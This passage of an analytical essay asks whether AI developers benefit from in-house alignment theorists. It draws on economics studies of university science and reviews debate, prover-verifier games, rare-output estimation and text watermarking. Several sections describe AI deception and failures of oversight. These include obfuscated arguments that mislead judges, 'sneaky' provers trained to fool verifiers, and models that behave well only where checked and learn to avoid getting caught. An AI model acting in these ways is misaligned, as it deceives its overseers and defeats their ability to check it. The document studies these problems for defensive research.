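The percentages are large partly because they reflect an increase of one standard deviation, which for university patents would nearly triple the average firm's exposure. A 1% increase in relevant university patents reduces a firm's own patents by about 0.26%, and a 1% increase in relevant PhD graduates raises them by about 0.34%.

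University patents can reduce a firm's research either because the firm buys the inventions instead of making its own, or because start-ups use them to compete with it. If buying were the main effect, the firm's market value should rise. It fell, which the paper takes as evidence that competition mattered more. The paper estimates that the growth of university patents and PhD training between 1986 and 2015 together reduced the average firm's patents by 1.5% a year and its publications by 1.1%.

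The estimates for PhD graduates do not show whether graduates bring new science into firms or just make researchers cheaper to hire. The first explanation would support the idea that knowledge has to enter a firm with people. The second is simpler and comes from the paper's own model, in which more graduates make researchers cheaper and firms therefore do more research.

The last column is the most relevant to alignment theory. Without the political instrument, more published papers were associated with more corporate patents and publications, as absorptive capacity would predict. Both associations disappeared in the regressions that used the instrument and accounted for the other two parts of public science. The earlier correlations probably arose because universities and companies were responding to the same opportunities. The same problem could affect Cohen and Levinthal's regressions,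 which had no comparable instrument.

But the measure of published knowledge can't show whether a firm without scientists misses things that a firm with scientists would notice. It defines relevance by the firm's own recent publications, so a firm that has published nothing has no relevant outside papers. At least half of the yearly records in the sample had none. Arora and colleagues repeated the analysis on the 2,194 firms that had published at least once, and again found no clear effect on patents, publications or research spending.

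The working paper had not been peer-reviewed. The same five economists later published the study in *Management Science* as *The Effect of University Science on Corporate Innovation*.

### Frontier firms and life sciences

Firms varied around this average. Arora and colleagues counted a firm as being at the technological frontier in any year when it ranked in the top tenth of the sample for patents that combined technologies in new ways. A 1% increase in university patents had almost no effect on the number of patents frontier firms produced, but reduced other firms' patents by about 0.22%. Frontier firms also benefited more from PhD graduates. A 1% increase in graduates raised their patents by about 0.39%, compared with 0.26% for other firms.

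Some of this gap may come from how frontier firms are defined, since a firm that produces many patents in a year is more likely both to count as a frontier firm and to score well on the outcome. The differences for publications and prominent scientists are smaller but less open to this objection. The comparison covers university patents and PhD graduates but not published papers, so it doesn't show how frontier firms respond to abstract knowledge, which would tell us the most about AI developers and alignment theory.

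Life sciences are the other exception the authors emphasise. Life-science firms employed 11 prominent scientists on average, compared with one in machinery, and the authors conclude that published knowledge complements in-house research there. The estimated effects are modest. A 1% increase in relevant papers raised life-science firms' publications by about 0.006% but lowered the comparison group's by 0.018%. Life-science firms gained less in patents from relevant papers than the comparison group did. University patents did not reduce life-science firms' publications, but they still reduced their patents. Computing and software firms' response to published papers was not clearly different from the comparison group's.

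Other studies of medicine found larger effects. According to Arora and colleagues, a 2019 study by Azoulay and co-authors found that an extra $10 million of NIH funding for a research area led to 2.3 more private patents. More than half of the patents resulting from NIH grants were for diseases the grants had not targeted. A company that read only the research on its own diseases would have missed much useful research, which is an argument for employing people who read widely. But Arora and colleagues warn against generalising from the life sciences, and their warning also applies to Cockburn and Henderson's findings on drug companies.

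### Were firms unable to use the papers, or was there little to use?

Arora and colleagues suggest in their conclusion that firms, especially those behind the frontier, lack the absorptive capacity to use outside ideas until someone turns those ideas into inventions or trains people in them. Many large companies have withdrawn from scientific research since the 1980s and may have lost the ability to understand research done elsewhere. If this is right, a company that hired more scientists would get more out of the literature.

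However, they give a different interpretation when they discuss the patent results. In their model, a firm invents more if published knowledge makes inventing cheaper. More papers did not lead to more patents, so they infer that the papers did not make inventing cheaper. If most academic papers contain nothing a given company can use, paying scientists to absorb them wastes money.

The results for firms that publish cast some doubt on the idea that companies only need scientists to use outside science. These firms had some in-house science and still did not respond clearly to more outside papers. They may have had too little, since a company counts as a publishing firm even if it produced only one paper in thirty years. But the estimates do not show that having scientists was enough.

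But the papers were probably of some use. University patents, which come out of much the same research, strongly affected companies. When relevant published knowledge increased, the market value of established firms fell slightly, and the authors suggest that start-ups were exploiting the knowledge at their expense. If that tentative explanation is right, the papers contained useful knowledge.

A third possibility that fits both sets of results is that many papers contained useful ideas that needed years of further work, more than a company's existing scientists could do. This is consistent with Leahy and Neary's model, in which a little more in-house research hardly improves absorption near the difficult end of their scale. In that case, hiring one or two theorists would achieve little, and a company would need either a substantial team or an outside group to develop the ideas first.

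An average can also hide a few very valuable papers. Firms in the 2023 study had a mean of more than 60,000 relevant papers each, and a firm with that many could gain a great deal from three while ignoring nearly all the rest. This matters especially for alignment theory, where one proof that a planned training method will fail could justify a theorist's salary, even if the year's other papers had no effect on the developer. The study's results are consistent with this possibility but provide no evidence for it.

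### Absorptive capacity without a measurement

Much of the literature on absorptive capacity discusses it without measuring it, and the later studies use proxies. Gambardella counted papers, Cockburn and Henderson looked at co-authorship, and Griffith and colleagues used research spending. Each of these might build absorptive capacity, but might also raise productivity for some other reason. In the 2020 model by Arora and colleagues, "internal absorptive capacity" means a firm's ability to learn from its own research rather than from universities.

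The 2023 study found that companies did not respond to outside papers and offered a lack of absorptive capacity as an explanation, but it did not measure whether the companies understood the papers. If they had responded, absorptive capacity would have explained that too, so the idea needs independent evidence before anyone bases a hiring decision on it.

A direct test would start with a list of outside results that turned out to be useful. For each one, a researcher would record which companies noticed it, when they understood it and whether they changed anything, then compare companies with and without scientists in that field. Arora and colleagues report that Baruffaldi and Poege (2020) found that firms were more likely to cite papers from conferences in which their own scientists had taken part. This is a step towards a direct test because it links particular outside papers to particular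 firms, but it concerns taking part in a conference, which costs far less than a research programme.

### How far the evidence carries over to AI

AI developers look most like the frontier firms in the 2023 study, which kept investing in research as public science grew. Arora and colleagues mention AI as an exception to large companies' general retreat from science. They cite a rise in companies' share of papers at the International Conference on Machine Learning, a leading AI conference, from 10% in 2004 to 30% in 2016. This shows that AI companies did a lot of research, but not that they did it to absorb academic work. Most of that research may have paid for itself through better products, as we would expect from the 2020 study.

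The samples are also a poor match for AI developers. They end in 2015, before Anthropic existed, and the two large ones contain only listed companies. A newer developer may be more like the start-ups that, according to the authors, took advantage of university research than like the established firms that failed to.

The outcomes differ even more. Patents per research dollar is a reasonable measure of success for a drug company, but a developer that used a theorem to abandon an unsafe training method would produce no patent and perhaps no paper. Studies like those above would count that developer as not having responded to outside science. None of them tested whether firms build absorptive capacity for knowledge that makes their products safer but no more profitable.

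Drug companies could also check quickly whether they had understood the outside science. Once academics had identified the enzyme, a company could test compounds against it to see which ones blocked it. An AI developer has no such test when it applies a theorem about honest answers to questions no human can check, so it may misunderstand the theorem for years without finding out. This makes expert judgement more valuable in alignment than in drug discovery, but it also makes it harder for a developer to tell whether its theorists' judgement is good.

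## What outside alignment theory could developers use, and how hard is it to use?

The drug companies that gained from academic biology drew on science that had already led to medicines. Outside alignment theory has no comparable record, so it is less clear that in-house theorists would find anything in it to use. The main candidates for useful theory are mathematical work on supervising systems stronger than their supervisors, the Alignment Research Center's attempt to explain model behaviour formally, singular learning theory, and agent foundations.

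### Who produces the theory and who pays

Developers train models partly by judging their answers, which gets harder as the answers draw on more knowledge than the judges have. Scalable oversight methods, such as debate, use AI systems to help with the judging. Theorists analyse these methods with computational complexity theory, the study of how much computation a problem requires, because it includes long-standing work on when a weak verifier can check a stronger prover's claims.

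One obstacle is the obfuscated argument, a long and plausible case for a false claim in which no available AI system can find the flaw. The supervisor hears no counterargument and accepts the claim. Geoffrey Irving, a former OpenAI and DeepMind researcher, told 80,000 Hours in 2026 that any scalable oversight method might face this problem and that nobody has a good solution. He hopes theorists can eventually show a developer that one training method fails on an obstacle like this while another succeeds. The developer would then try to reproduce the result at scale with its own models.

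Irving is chief scientist of Resolution, a non-profit that aims to employ 40 to 80 people within two years. Clark (2026) reported in *Import AI 461* that researchers from the UK AI Security Institute and the research group Timaeus founded it under the name Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, the foundation is its only funder so far and will provide $108 million, plus $52 million that depends on hiring and computing needs. Resolution plans to work on several kinds of theory, so it is unclear how much of the grant will go to supervision theory. OpenAI has given about £5.6 million to the UK AI Security Institute's Alignment Project, which covers complexity theory among other subjects. Coefficient Giving, then called Open Philanthropy, funded research on AI safety and complexity theory at the University of Texas at Austin.

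A developer normally learns how a model behaves by running it on a sample of inputs, but a model that does something disastrous once in a billion cases will probably pass this test. To address this, the Alignment Research Center (ARC), a non-profit, wants to estimate such behaviour from the model's weights, the numbers set during training.

In *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling*, Wu, Lecomte and colleagues (2026) estimate the average output of a simple kind of neural network with random weights. They start with the distribution of the inputs and approximate how each layer changes it, until they reach the average output. For a network *n* neurons wide, sampling takes time proportional to *n*²/ε² to reach an error of about ε. Their best algorithm takes time proportional to *n*/ε², if the depth is fixed and the required error is small enough. In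 tests on networks with four hidden layers of 256 neurons, their algorithms beat sampling across a very wide range of compute, sometimes by a factor of more than 100.

If ARC could extend the method to trained models, a developer could estimate how often a model would cause a catastrophe and train it until the estimate was acceptably low. But training gives the weights a structure that random weights lack. One of ARC's researchers writes in a personal account, *A Mike's-Eye View of ARC's Research*, that ARC does not yet fully understand any non-trivial problem of this type. Open Philanthropy gave ARC a grant of $1.25 million in November 2022 and another of $265,000. ARC also housed the model-testing project that later split off as METR, so some of this money may have paid for testing.

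Timaeus uses singular learning theory, a branch of statistics, to work out how training data and a neural network's design determine what the network learns. A developer might use the theory to notice that a model has changed how it solves a problem even though its test scores look the same. Open Philanthropy recommended two grants to Timaeus totalling $1,557,000. This is about a hundredth of the new grant to Resolution, whose founding team includes several of Timaeus's leaders.

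Agent foundations is the mathematical study of what it means for a system to have beliefs and goals and to make decisions, including when it has to reason about itself or about others that can predict it. In principle, a developer could decide what to test for by using a precise account of when a system has reason to resist correction. Funding for this work seems far smaller. The Survival and Flourishing Fund's *SFF-2025 S-Process Recommendations Announcement* (2025) listed $165,000 from the investor Jaan Tallinn for technical research at the Agent Foundations Field Network. Resolution also names agent foundations among its areas of interest.

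### How hard each body of theory is to absorb

Cohen and Levinthal's five properties give a rough way to compare these bodies of work. The ratings below are judgements, and a "high" rating means the property makes the work harder to absorb.

| Property | Supervising stronger systems | ARC's explanations | Singular learning theory | Agent foundations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Complexity | High: proofs combine complexity theory with game theory | High: the algorithms track how many neurons vary together | High: it combines algebraic geometry with Bayesian statistics | High: it uses logic, probability and decision theory |
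| Poor fit to the firm's needs | Medium: developers plan to use such methods, but the proofs simplify the models | High: the theorems cover random networks | Medium: the estimates apply to trained networks, but the theorems describe Bayesian learning | High: much of it concerns idealised agents |
| Dependence on earlier results | Medium: many computer scientists know the older results | High: some problems need too much of ARC's own background to hand to others | High: it rests on mathematics that few engineers study | Medium: there are several loosely connected lines of work |
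| Pace | Medium: obfuscated arguments remain unsolved, but AI tools may speed up proofs | High: ARC's earlier overviews leave out much of its current agenda | Medium: the central theorem is settled, but the estimation methods are recent | Low: the field is small |
| Lack of codification | Low: papers spell out the assumptions and proofs | High: the code is public, but "mechanistic", a central term, has no clear definition | Medium: the formula is explicit, but choosing the settings takes experience | Medium: some of it appears only in forum posts |

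The last row is less favourable than one might expect for work built on explicit proofs, because much of what ARC knows is about which proofs to attempt and what would count as an explanation. Publishing habits also make outside theory harder to use. Transformer's *The perils of AI safety's insularity* reports that AI safety researchers often publish on internet forums instead of in peer-reviewed venues, partly for speed. A developer's staff therefore have to do some of the checking that referees would otherwise have done.

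Outside theorists can also make their own work easier to use. *My Trip to the Alignment Research Center* (2025) describes ARC's earlier problem, how to get a model to report what it knows, as philosophically sensible but hard to turn into experiments on current models. ARC later switched to trying to outperform sampling, which *Competing with sampling* (2025) explains partly on the grounds that this goal is more concrete and closer to useful applications.

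Supervision theory and singular learning theory are probably moderately hard to use, which in Leahy and Neary's terms is where a firm's own research helps most. Agent foundations and ARC's work on trained networks may still be so hard to use that one or two in-house theorists would make little difference.

### Singular learning theory in detail

Singular learning theory describes an idealised learner that starts with a probability for every possible setting of a network's weights and updates these probabilities on *n* training examples. It compares regions of similar settings by their free energy, which is minus the logarithm of the prior probability in the region weighted by how well its settings fit the data. The learner gives more probability to regions with lower free energy. For a region around a good solution *w*\*, the statistician Sumio Watanabe showed that, leaving out smaller terms,

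*F* ≈ *nL*(*w*\*) + λ log *n*

where *L*(*w*\*) is the solution's average loss, a measure of how badly it fits each example, log is the natural logarithm, and λ is the learning coefficient. The first term penalises poor fit and the second penalises complexity.

The learning coefficient, λ, measures how quickly the set of good-enough weights shrinks as the standard gets stricter. If weights count as good enough when their loss is within ε of the lowest possible, their volume shrinks roughly like ε to the power λ. For example, a network might have one weight, *w*, whose best value is zero. If its loss is *w*², the good-enough weights lie between −√ε and √ε, so their volume is proportional to ε to the power ½, and λ is ½. If its loss is *w*⁴, the loss is flatter near zero, so more weights are good enough, and λ is ¼.

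In textbook statistical models, each parameter adds ½ to λ. This rule fails for neural networks because many different settings of the weights produce the same behaviour. If a network uses two weights only through their product, doubling one and halving the other doesn't change the output, so together they add ½ instead of 1. Counting weights therefore overstates how complex a trained network is. Daniel Murfet, who led research at Timaeus before co-founding Resolution, likewise argues that the Bayesian preference for simplicity is not just a preference for short descriptions.

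Suppose, using invented numbers, that a network could learn either a crude rule with a loss of 0.51 and a λ of 100, or an accurate rule with a loss of 0.50 and a λ of 200. With 10,000 examples, the crude rule has a free energy of about 6,020 and the accurate one about 6,840, so learning favors the crude rule. With a million examples, the figures are about 511,400 and 502,800, so learning favors the accurate rule. The switch comes at around 117,000 examples and can be abrupt. A developer that tested the model before the switch would have tested a different rule from the one the model ended up with.

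Nobody can calculate λ exactly for a large network, so researchers estimate it by checking how much the loss rises when they move the weights slightly. They start at the trained weights, take many small steps that combine random noise with a pull towards lower loss, and add a further pull back towards the starting point. The usual estimate is

λ̂ = (*n* / log *n*) × (average loss at the visited points − loss at the trained weights)

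With 100,000 examples, *n*/log *n* is about 8,690. If the loss is 2.000 at the trained weights and averages 2.010 at the visited points, the estimate is 87. If the steps were too small and the average reached only 2.005, the estimate would be 43, and a developer couldn't detect the mistake from that number alone.

To tell whether an estimate means anything, an engineer has to know:

- **Whether training had settled.** If better weights lie nearby, the steps will find them, and the estimate can even turn negative.
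- **Whether the steps explored enough.** The engineer needs to repeat the run with different step sizes and lengths and see whether the answer holds steady.
- **How strong the pull back was.** A stronger pull keeps the steps closer to the start and can lower the estimate, so two models are comparable only if the settings were the same.
- **Which data the loss came from.** A network has one coefficient for computer code and another for conversation.
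- **What counts as an example.** The words in a text depend on one another, so it isn't obvious whether *n* should count words or documents.
- **How far real training resembles the idealised learner.** Developers train by adjusting one set of weights step by step, and the theorem does not cover this procedure.
- **What a change in λ can show.** It can reveal that a network has changed its solution, but not whether the new one is honest.

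A good experimental engineer could learn to make most of these checks from a tutorial and some practice. A theorist would help most with comparing real training to the idealised learner, because that requires knowing which steps of the proof depend on the idealisation.

In its first update after launching in October 2023, Timaeus said it was unclear whether anyone could estimate the theory's central quantities at sufficient scale. In its review of 2024, the group reported confirming key predictions and extending its main techniques to models with billions of parameters. This is the group's own assessment, and it shows that the calculation is feasible on such models. It is harder to show that the estimates are accurate, because there are no exact values to compare them with at that size.

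Resolution's launch announcement names no developer that has used the theory in training or in a safety assessment. It also acknowledges that no existing non-profit working on alignment theory has yet affected how deep learning works at the scale of the largest models. A developer may have tried the technique without saying so, but there is no documented use of it.

### Is there anything to absorb?

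Much of the evidence that theory has yielded little comes from people who work on it. Resolution's admission supports its argument that small non-profits cannot do the job and donors should fund a large one, but it is also an unflattering judgment by people who have spent years in the field. ARC's researchers are similarly frank. They hope, among other things, to detect when a model gives a good answer for the wrong reasons, but *A Mike's-Eye View* reports that nobody has turned this into a well-defined mathematical conjecture. A reply on ARC's behalf under *Returning to ARC* concedes that ARC's methods cannot yet fully explain even the simplest trained networks.

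Paul Christiano, who founded ARC and returned to run it in 2026, gives it about a 10% chance of meeting its most ambitious goals before AI makes its researchers obsolete. He also puts the chance that existing methods break down before AI is broadly superhuman at only 20–30% (Christiano 2026, *Returning to ARC*). On that estimate, developers will most likely never need ARC's backup plan, although he adds that they could still fail by applying workable methods badly.

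A more basic objection, from a commenter on the post, is that alignment depends on what people meant and on what the system's actions do in the world, and neither is in the model's weights. On this view, a complete explanation of the model's computation would not show which parts of it matter. ARC's plan does include finding something to align models to, but its researchers have spent little time on this recently.

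Developers have mostly relied on experiments. Irving recalls that in 2018 or 2019, when he and Dario Amodei, now Anthropic's chief executive, were both at OpenAI, Amodei argued that a model trained on plenty of good behaviour would keep behaving well as it grew. This is an opponent's account, but the position is reasonable. Irving attributes developers' lack of interest in theory to the decades in which experiments have worked well in machine learning, and he allows that the developers may be right.

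He replies that all of this experience comes from models whose work people can still judge. A Go program trained only against a weak opponent of fixed strength learns tricks that beat that opponent, then loses badly to a strong one. A model that becomes more capable than its supervisors might likewise learn tricks that get past them. Today's models also cannot sustain an argument for more than a few exchanges, so researchers can learn little from experiments on them about supervising a system that can argue for hours. A theorist can at least study a mathematical model of such a system.

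Christiano worries about models that behave well only to avoid penalties. Such a model can act like one that shares its developer's goals wherever the developer can check, so further training on observed behaviour may teach it to avoid getting caught. He expects the existing methods to fail together if they fail, so adding more of them would give little protection. OpenAI accepts some of this reasoning, and wrote in its grant announcement that outside foundational work would become especially important if current methods did not scale.

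These arguments give good reasons to doubt that experiments on today's models will be enough, but they do not show that theory can supply what the experiments miss. Obfuscated arguments, the best example of an obstacle that matters more as models improve, were first found in an experiment in which Beth Barnes, then at OpenAI, had people argue about physics problems in front of a judge. The theoretical account came later. Irving's point about Go also rests on experiments, and Resolution plans to run small experiments designed to imitate the superhuman case. It describes its future proofs as "toy" and expects that further tests could always strengthen them.

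The theory most usable now is therefore a warning about methods that developers already plan to rely on. A developer that intends to have models supervise their successors can check its plan against the problem of obfuscated arguments before that problem is solved. This gives the first premise some support, but a developer does not need a team of theorists to understand one well-publicised obstacle.

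The rest of the case depends on results that do not exist yet. Without them, the absorption argument fails, however difficult the mathematics is. Christiano thinks that if ARC's approach is going to fail, there is a significant chance ARC will find out within 6 to 12 months, so a developer may soon have better evidence about at least one of these bodies of work.

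## What alignment theory have developers taken up, and who did the work?

The theory that developers have most clearly used is about labelling text. Scott Aaronson, a complexity theorist, devised a way to watermark a language model's output while working at OpenAI in 2022, and Google and Anthropic both adopted versions of it before OpenAI did. Developers have also run experiments on debate, prover-verifier games and the estimation of rare outputs, which have more to do with alignment than watermarking does, but there is no clear public record of any of these methods being used in a deployed model.

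### Theorists at OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic

OpenAI divides its alignment staff by problem, which makes theorists hard to count. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Science*, a job advertisement, one team works on training models to act on what users intend and to report their own limitations honestly. The team publishes some of its results and builds promising techniques into deployed models. OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment Oversight* describes a team that develops ways to supervise and correct AI systems, including tools that monitor the actions of Codex, the company's coding agent. A third team studies whether a model's written reasoning reveals what it is doing. According to OpenAI's *Researcher, Alignment CoT Monitorability*, that team's monitors are used on the company's largest reinforcement learning runs. These descriptions give no headcounts, and most of the work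 they describe is experimental.

Some of the staff have theoretical training. *OpenAI Safety Team*, a page from MATS, a training programme for alignment researchers, lists Kaiwen Wang, who now works on AI safety and reinforcement learning. His earlier projects ranged from the core theory of reinforcement learning to algorithms for language models. Someone with this background may be well able to understand outside theory without being an in-house theorist.

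OpenAI has also closed two teams. In May 2024, after both leaders of its Superalignment team resigned, it dissolved the team, which had studied how to supervise systems more capable than people. That September it announced a leader for a new mission alignment team, but Platformer's *OpenAI disbanded its mission alignment team* reports that the company later moved the team's seven employees elsewhere. The second closure matters less for theory because that team's job was to promote OpenAI's stated mission.

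Christiano led alignment research at OpenAI from 2017 to 2021, before he founded ARC. The OpenAI Foundation, the charity that controls the company, has now appointed him to its board and to the committee that oversees safety practices. He can ask whether a training method rests on a sound argument, but a board member doesn't apply theory to training runs day to day. OpenAI relies partly on paid outsiders for new theory. It co-funds the Alignment Project, which has more than £27 million in total and also covers economic theory and game theory.

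Papers on debate identify at least two theorists at Google DeepMind, Jonah Brown-Cohen and Georgios Piliouras. The cases below don't identify any Anthropic employee who works mainly on theory. Authorship gives only a minimum, so either company may employ theorists not named here.

### Debate

The alignment method called debate began inside a developer, OpenAI. In *AI safety via debate*, Irving, Christiano and Amodei (2018) proposed that two AI systems argue for opposite answers in front of a human judge. They used complexity theory to ask how hard the questions could be for a judge with limited time to still settle them this way. If a single system offers an answer with supporting evidence, the judge can settle questions whose answers have short, checkable proofs, a class called NP. If two systems argue over many rounds and both play perfectly, the judge can settle any question in PSPACE.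 This class is thought to be much larger than NP and contains every problem that a computer can solve with a reasonable amount of memory, however long it takes.

Arguing helps because it narrows down what the judge has to check. Suppose two debaters disagree about the result of a million-step calculation that the judge has no time to repeat. One debater states the halfway result, and the other says which half contains the mistake. They do the same with that half, and after about 20 rounds the judge has only one step to check.

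Irving and his co-authors called these arguments "analogies only" because they did not expect any practical training method to solve every problem in PSPACE. In their far simpler experiment, two programs took turns revealing pixels of a handwritten digit to a weak image classifier, each arguing for a different digit, such as a 5 or a 6. When the classifier saw six pixels, debate raised its accuracy from 59.4% to 88.9%. Researchers soon began to study debate more formally, and *(When) Is Truth-telling Favored in AI Debate?* (2019) modelled when the truthful side wins.

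Irving moved to DeepMind, and much of the theoretical work moved there with him. The 2018 theorem assumed that the debaters had unlimited computing power. In 2023 Irving, Brown-Cohen and Piliouras published "doubly-efficient" protocols, in which an honest debater can win with a realistic amount of computation even if the dishonest one has vastly more. The judge also does much less work than solving the problem would take.

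Obfuscated arguments, which contain a flaw that nobody can find, were still an obstacle. Brown-Cohen, Piliouras and Irving, who had by then left for the UK AI Security Institute, changed the second debater's task in *Avoiding Obfuscation with Prover-Estimator Debate* (2025). A prover, Alice, breaks a claim into subclaims. An estimator, Bob, only assigns a probability to each, and Alice then has to argue that a particular probability is too high or too low.

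Suppose Alice supports a false claim with 1,000 plausible subclaims, one of which is false. Under the older rules, Bob had to point to the false one or lose. Now he can give each subclaim a probability of 99.9%. If he treats them as independent, the chance that all are true is 0.999 to the power 1,000, or about 37%, so he can cast doubt on the conclusion without finding the flaw. Alice gains almost nothing by challenging him on a true subclaim, because his estimate is off by only 0.001.

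The same arithmetic lets Bob make an honest argument look doubtful, because he can assign a probability of 99.9% to each of its 1,000 subclaims even if all of them are true. The protocol therefore needs a stability condition, roughly that the conclusion must not depend on such small differences in probability. Without stability, an honest estimator can still defeat a dishonest prover, but an honest prover may fail to establish something true. A developer that wanted to use the protocol would need to find out which of its questions have stable arguments, because the proof doesn't identify them.

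The experiments gave mixed results. *An Approach to Technical AGI Safety and Security* (2025), Google DeepMind's safety plan, reviews several of them. Two early studies with human debaters did not significantly improve judges' accuracy. A 2023 study found that debate worked with strong human debaters but not when GPT-4 replaced them. In Google DeepMind's 2024 experiments, weak language models judged debates between stronger ones. Debate helped when the debaters could read a text that the judge couldn't see. Without that advantage, it did not significantly outperform asking the judge directly. In another study, training models by having them debate copies of themselves raised the judge's accuracy by about 4%.

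All of these models are now old, and none was a perfect player, so the results do not contradict the theorems, but they show how little can be learned from the theorems about a particular model. A researcher who knows both the theorems and the models can tell whether a failed experiment is evidence against debate itself or only against the debaters, which is part of what an in-house theorist might do.

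Researchers continued to extend the theory in 2026. *Debate is efficient with your time* calculates how much of a debate the judge has to read. For a very broad class of problems, the number of bits the judge reads grows only with the logarithm of the question's length, so squaring the length roughly doubles the reading. *How to Have a Sensitive Debate* builds on the framework from the prover-estimator paper to design protocols that consult human judgement as rarely as possible. *When Honesty is Not Enough in AI Debate* warns that two debaters can be honest and follow the rules and still disclose information they should not.

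Google DeepMind recognised the value of debate, assimilated it well enough that its staff proved some of the new theorems, and applied it in experiments. However, it had also hired the person who proposed the idea. That fits the view that firms gain knowledge by hiring people, but it fits equally well with a researcher continuing his own project in a new job. Because the people who absorbed the theory had also produced much of it, the case doesn't show how the company would have treated the same theorems from strangers.

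### Prover-verifier games

Prover-verifier games are a better example of a developer using outside theory. Cem Anil and colleagues, then at the University of Toronto, proposed them in 2021. A powerful system, the prover, tries to convince a weaker one, the verifier, and both learn from the results. The researchers hoped the two would settle into a state where the verifier can rely on the prover's arguments because it has learned to reject misleading ones. According to *Mitigating Legibility Tax with Decoupled Prover-Verifier Games* (2026), the early work covered only yes-or-no questions, and the prover always argued for "yes".

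In *Prover-Verifier Games improve legibility of LLM outputs*, Kirchner and colleagues (2024) at OpenAI turned the prover-verifier game into a method for training language models on grade-school mathematics. A small verifier learned to predict whether a solution was correct. A larger model earned reward in a "helpful" role for correct solutions that the verifier rated as correct, and in a "sneaky" role for wrong solutions that the verifier rated as correct. The researchers then retrained the verifier on the new solutions and repeated the process.

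The verifier became harder to fool over these rounds. People who checked solutions under time pressure became better at judging the helpful model's work and worse at judging the sneaky model's. The helpful model was easier to check but less accurate than a model trained only to get the right answer. Other researchers now call this loss of accuracy the legibility tax. *Mitigating Legibility Tax* proposes to avoid it by having one model solve the problem and another rewrite the solution in a form that the verifier can check.

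OpenAI's researchers took all three steps, in that they recognised an academic idea, understood it well enough to redesign it, and ran an experiment with it. This doesn't seem to have needed a full-time theorist, because the rules of the game are easy to state and the hard part was getting two language models to train against each other on real problems. The researchers do thank Boaz Barak, a theoretical computer scientist who had joined OpenAI that year, for feedback on drafts. If his feedback mattered, it is an example of how an in-house theorist can help colleagues without being listed as an author.

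The experiment also left out the case that worries alignment theorists most, questions whose answers no human can check. The training used problems with known answers, because otherwise nobody could tell correct solutions from sneaky ones. Kirchner and colleagues hoped that later work would need few known answers or none. Until it does, the method can't be relied on for questions that humans can't check. OpenAI's paper does not report using the method in a product.

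Jan Hendrik Kirchner, the lead author, had earlier built and tested Aaronson's watermark at OpenAI. He looks like what the absorptive-capacity literature calls a gatekeeper, an employee who follows theoretical work and turns it into something colleagues can use. He did this by writing code and running experiments.

### The estimation of rare outputs

In 2024 ARC compared several ways of estimating how likely a model is to behave in ways too rare to appear in ordinary tests. *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, by Gabriel Wu and Jacob Hilton, tested these methods on small language models, estimating how likely each was to produce a particular word or symbol when its input came from a specified source, such as English text or computer code.

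They tried two approaches. Importance sampling searches for inputs that trigger the rare output, then corrects for the search. If the search makes an input a thousand times more common than it naturally is, each appearance counts as a thousandth. Activation extrapolation records the model's internal activity on ordinary inputs and calculates how often that activity would stray far enough to produce the rare output. The second approach is closer to ARC's larger aim of predicting behaviour by explaining what happens inside a model.

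The table shows average errors for two of the small models, with lower numbers being better.

| Method | One model | Another model |
|---|---|---|
| Always guess the same probability | 6.47 | 6.87 |
| Extrapolation with a simple bell curve | 5.77 | 6.12 |
| Extrapolation from separate parts of the activity | 3.82 | 4.94 |
| Search guided by gradients | 2.22 | 3.23 |
| Search by repeated random changes | 3.29 | 3.16 |

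Both approaches beat guessing, but searching for bad inputs worked better than extrapolating from the model's internals. Searching is also the less theoretical method, and a developer's security testers might have thought of it themselves.

*Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) later found that search often finds no trigger for the rarest outputs and so estimates their probability as zero, while extrapolation tends to overestimate it. A developer that didn't know this might read the zero as evidence of safety. The paper proposes estimating the probability in stages. A one-in-a-billion event is hard to observe directly, but it can be treated as the last of nine steps, each with a one-in-ten chance once the previous one has happened, and a tester can estimate each chance from a modest sample.

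Anthropic's researchers published their own method for forecasting rare behaviours in February 2025. They measured how likely each of many test prompts was to produce a harmful response, and found that the highest of these probabilities grew in a regular way as they added prompts. This let them extrapolate from a small test to the much larger number of prompts a released model receives. Engineers do something similar when they estimate the worst flood in a century from a few decades of river records.

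The two papers deal with almost the same problem, and ARC's came out four months earlier, but Anthropic's method uses the model's responses to prompts and does not depend on any result in ARC's paper. Any company with millions of users also has its own reason to worry about rare failures. A citation would show recognition, meaning that Anthropic's researchers knew of the earlier work, but not that it changed what they did. This pair should not count as uptake without better evidence of a connection.

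### A watermark devised at OpenAI

Aaronson's watermark is the best example of what happens to an in-house theorist's result, because the record covers both the invention and the decisions that followed. When Filan (2023) interviewed him, Aaronson was a professor at the University of Texas at Austin who had come to OpenAI for a year as a visitor, to study AI safety from the theoretical side. Aaronson says in *Anthropic’s LLM watermarking* that he worked out the scheme in autumn 2022.

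A language model writes by giving each possible next token (a word or part of a word) a probability and then choosing one at random. The watermark changes only the source of the randomness. A secret key and the last few tokens determine a number *R* between 0 and 1 for each possible next token. The model then picks the token with the largest value of *R* to the power 1/*p*, where *p* is the token's probability.

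Anthropic's *How Claude's text watermark works* (2026) gives the example of a sentence that begins "The weather today was cold and". Suppose the model gives "overcast" a probability of 0.6 and "grey" 0.4, and the key produces the numbers 0.5 for "overcast" and 0.7 for "grey". Then "overcast" scores 0.5 to the power 1.67, or about 0.32, and "grey" scores 0.7 to the power 2.5, or about 0.41. The model writes "grey" because its score is higher. The larger exponent lowers the less likely word's score just enough that, over all possible keys, the model still writes "overcast" 60% of the time, so a reader sees nothing unusual.

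Anyone with the key can recalculate *R* for each word of a text and give the word a score of −ln(1 − *R*). The average score is 1 in text written without the key, and higher in watermarked text because the model favoured words with a high *R*. If the model always had two equally likely words to choose from, the average would be 1.5. Over 100 words, the total would then be about 150. Ordinary text would total about 100, with a standard deviation of 10, so chance is a very unlikely explanation for the difference. Real text gives weaker evidence because the model often has little choice of word. After "2 + 2 =", for example, it has no real choice, and the average stays at 1.

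OpenAI therefore had a theorist with a result, an engineer who had made it work, and a model to use it on, but its leadership decided not to deploy the watermark. Aaronson says they worried that customers would leave for a rival that did not watermark. They had some reason to worry. According to a press report on internal documents, quoted by Willison (2024), nearly 30% of ChatGPT users surveyed by OpenAI said they would use it less if it added watermarks and a rival didn't. The obstacle was commercial, so more absorptive capacity would not have removed it.

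Google deployed a watermark first. *Watermarks Without Verification* (2026) reports that Google has used SynthID-Text in Gemini since 2024 and has published the method and a test on nearly 20 million live responses. Aaronson says SynthID-Text is very similar to his own proposal. In August 2026 Anthropic announced that future Claude models would use a version of SynthID-Text, and traced that family of methods back to Aaronson. Anthropic's *How Claude marks AI-generated content* now lists the watermark for its current models and many older ones.

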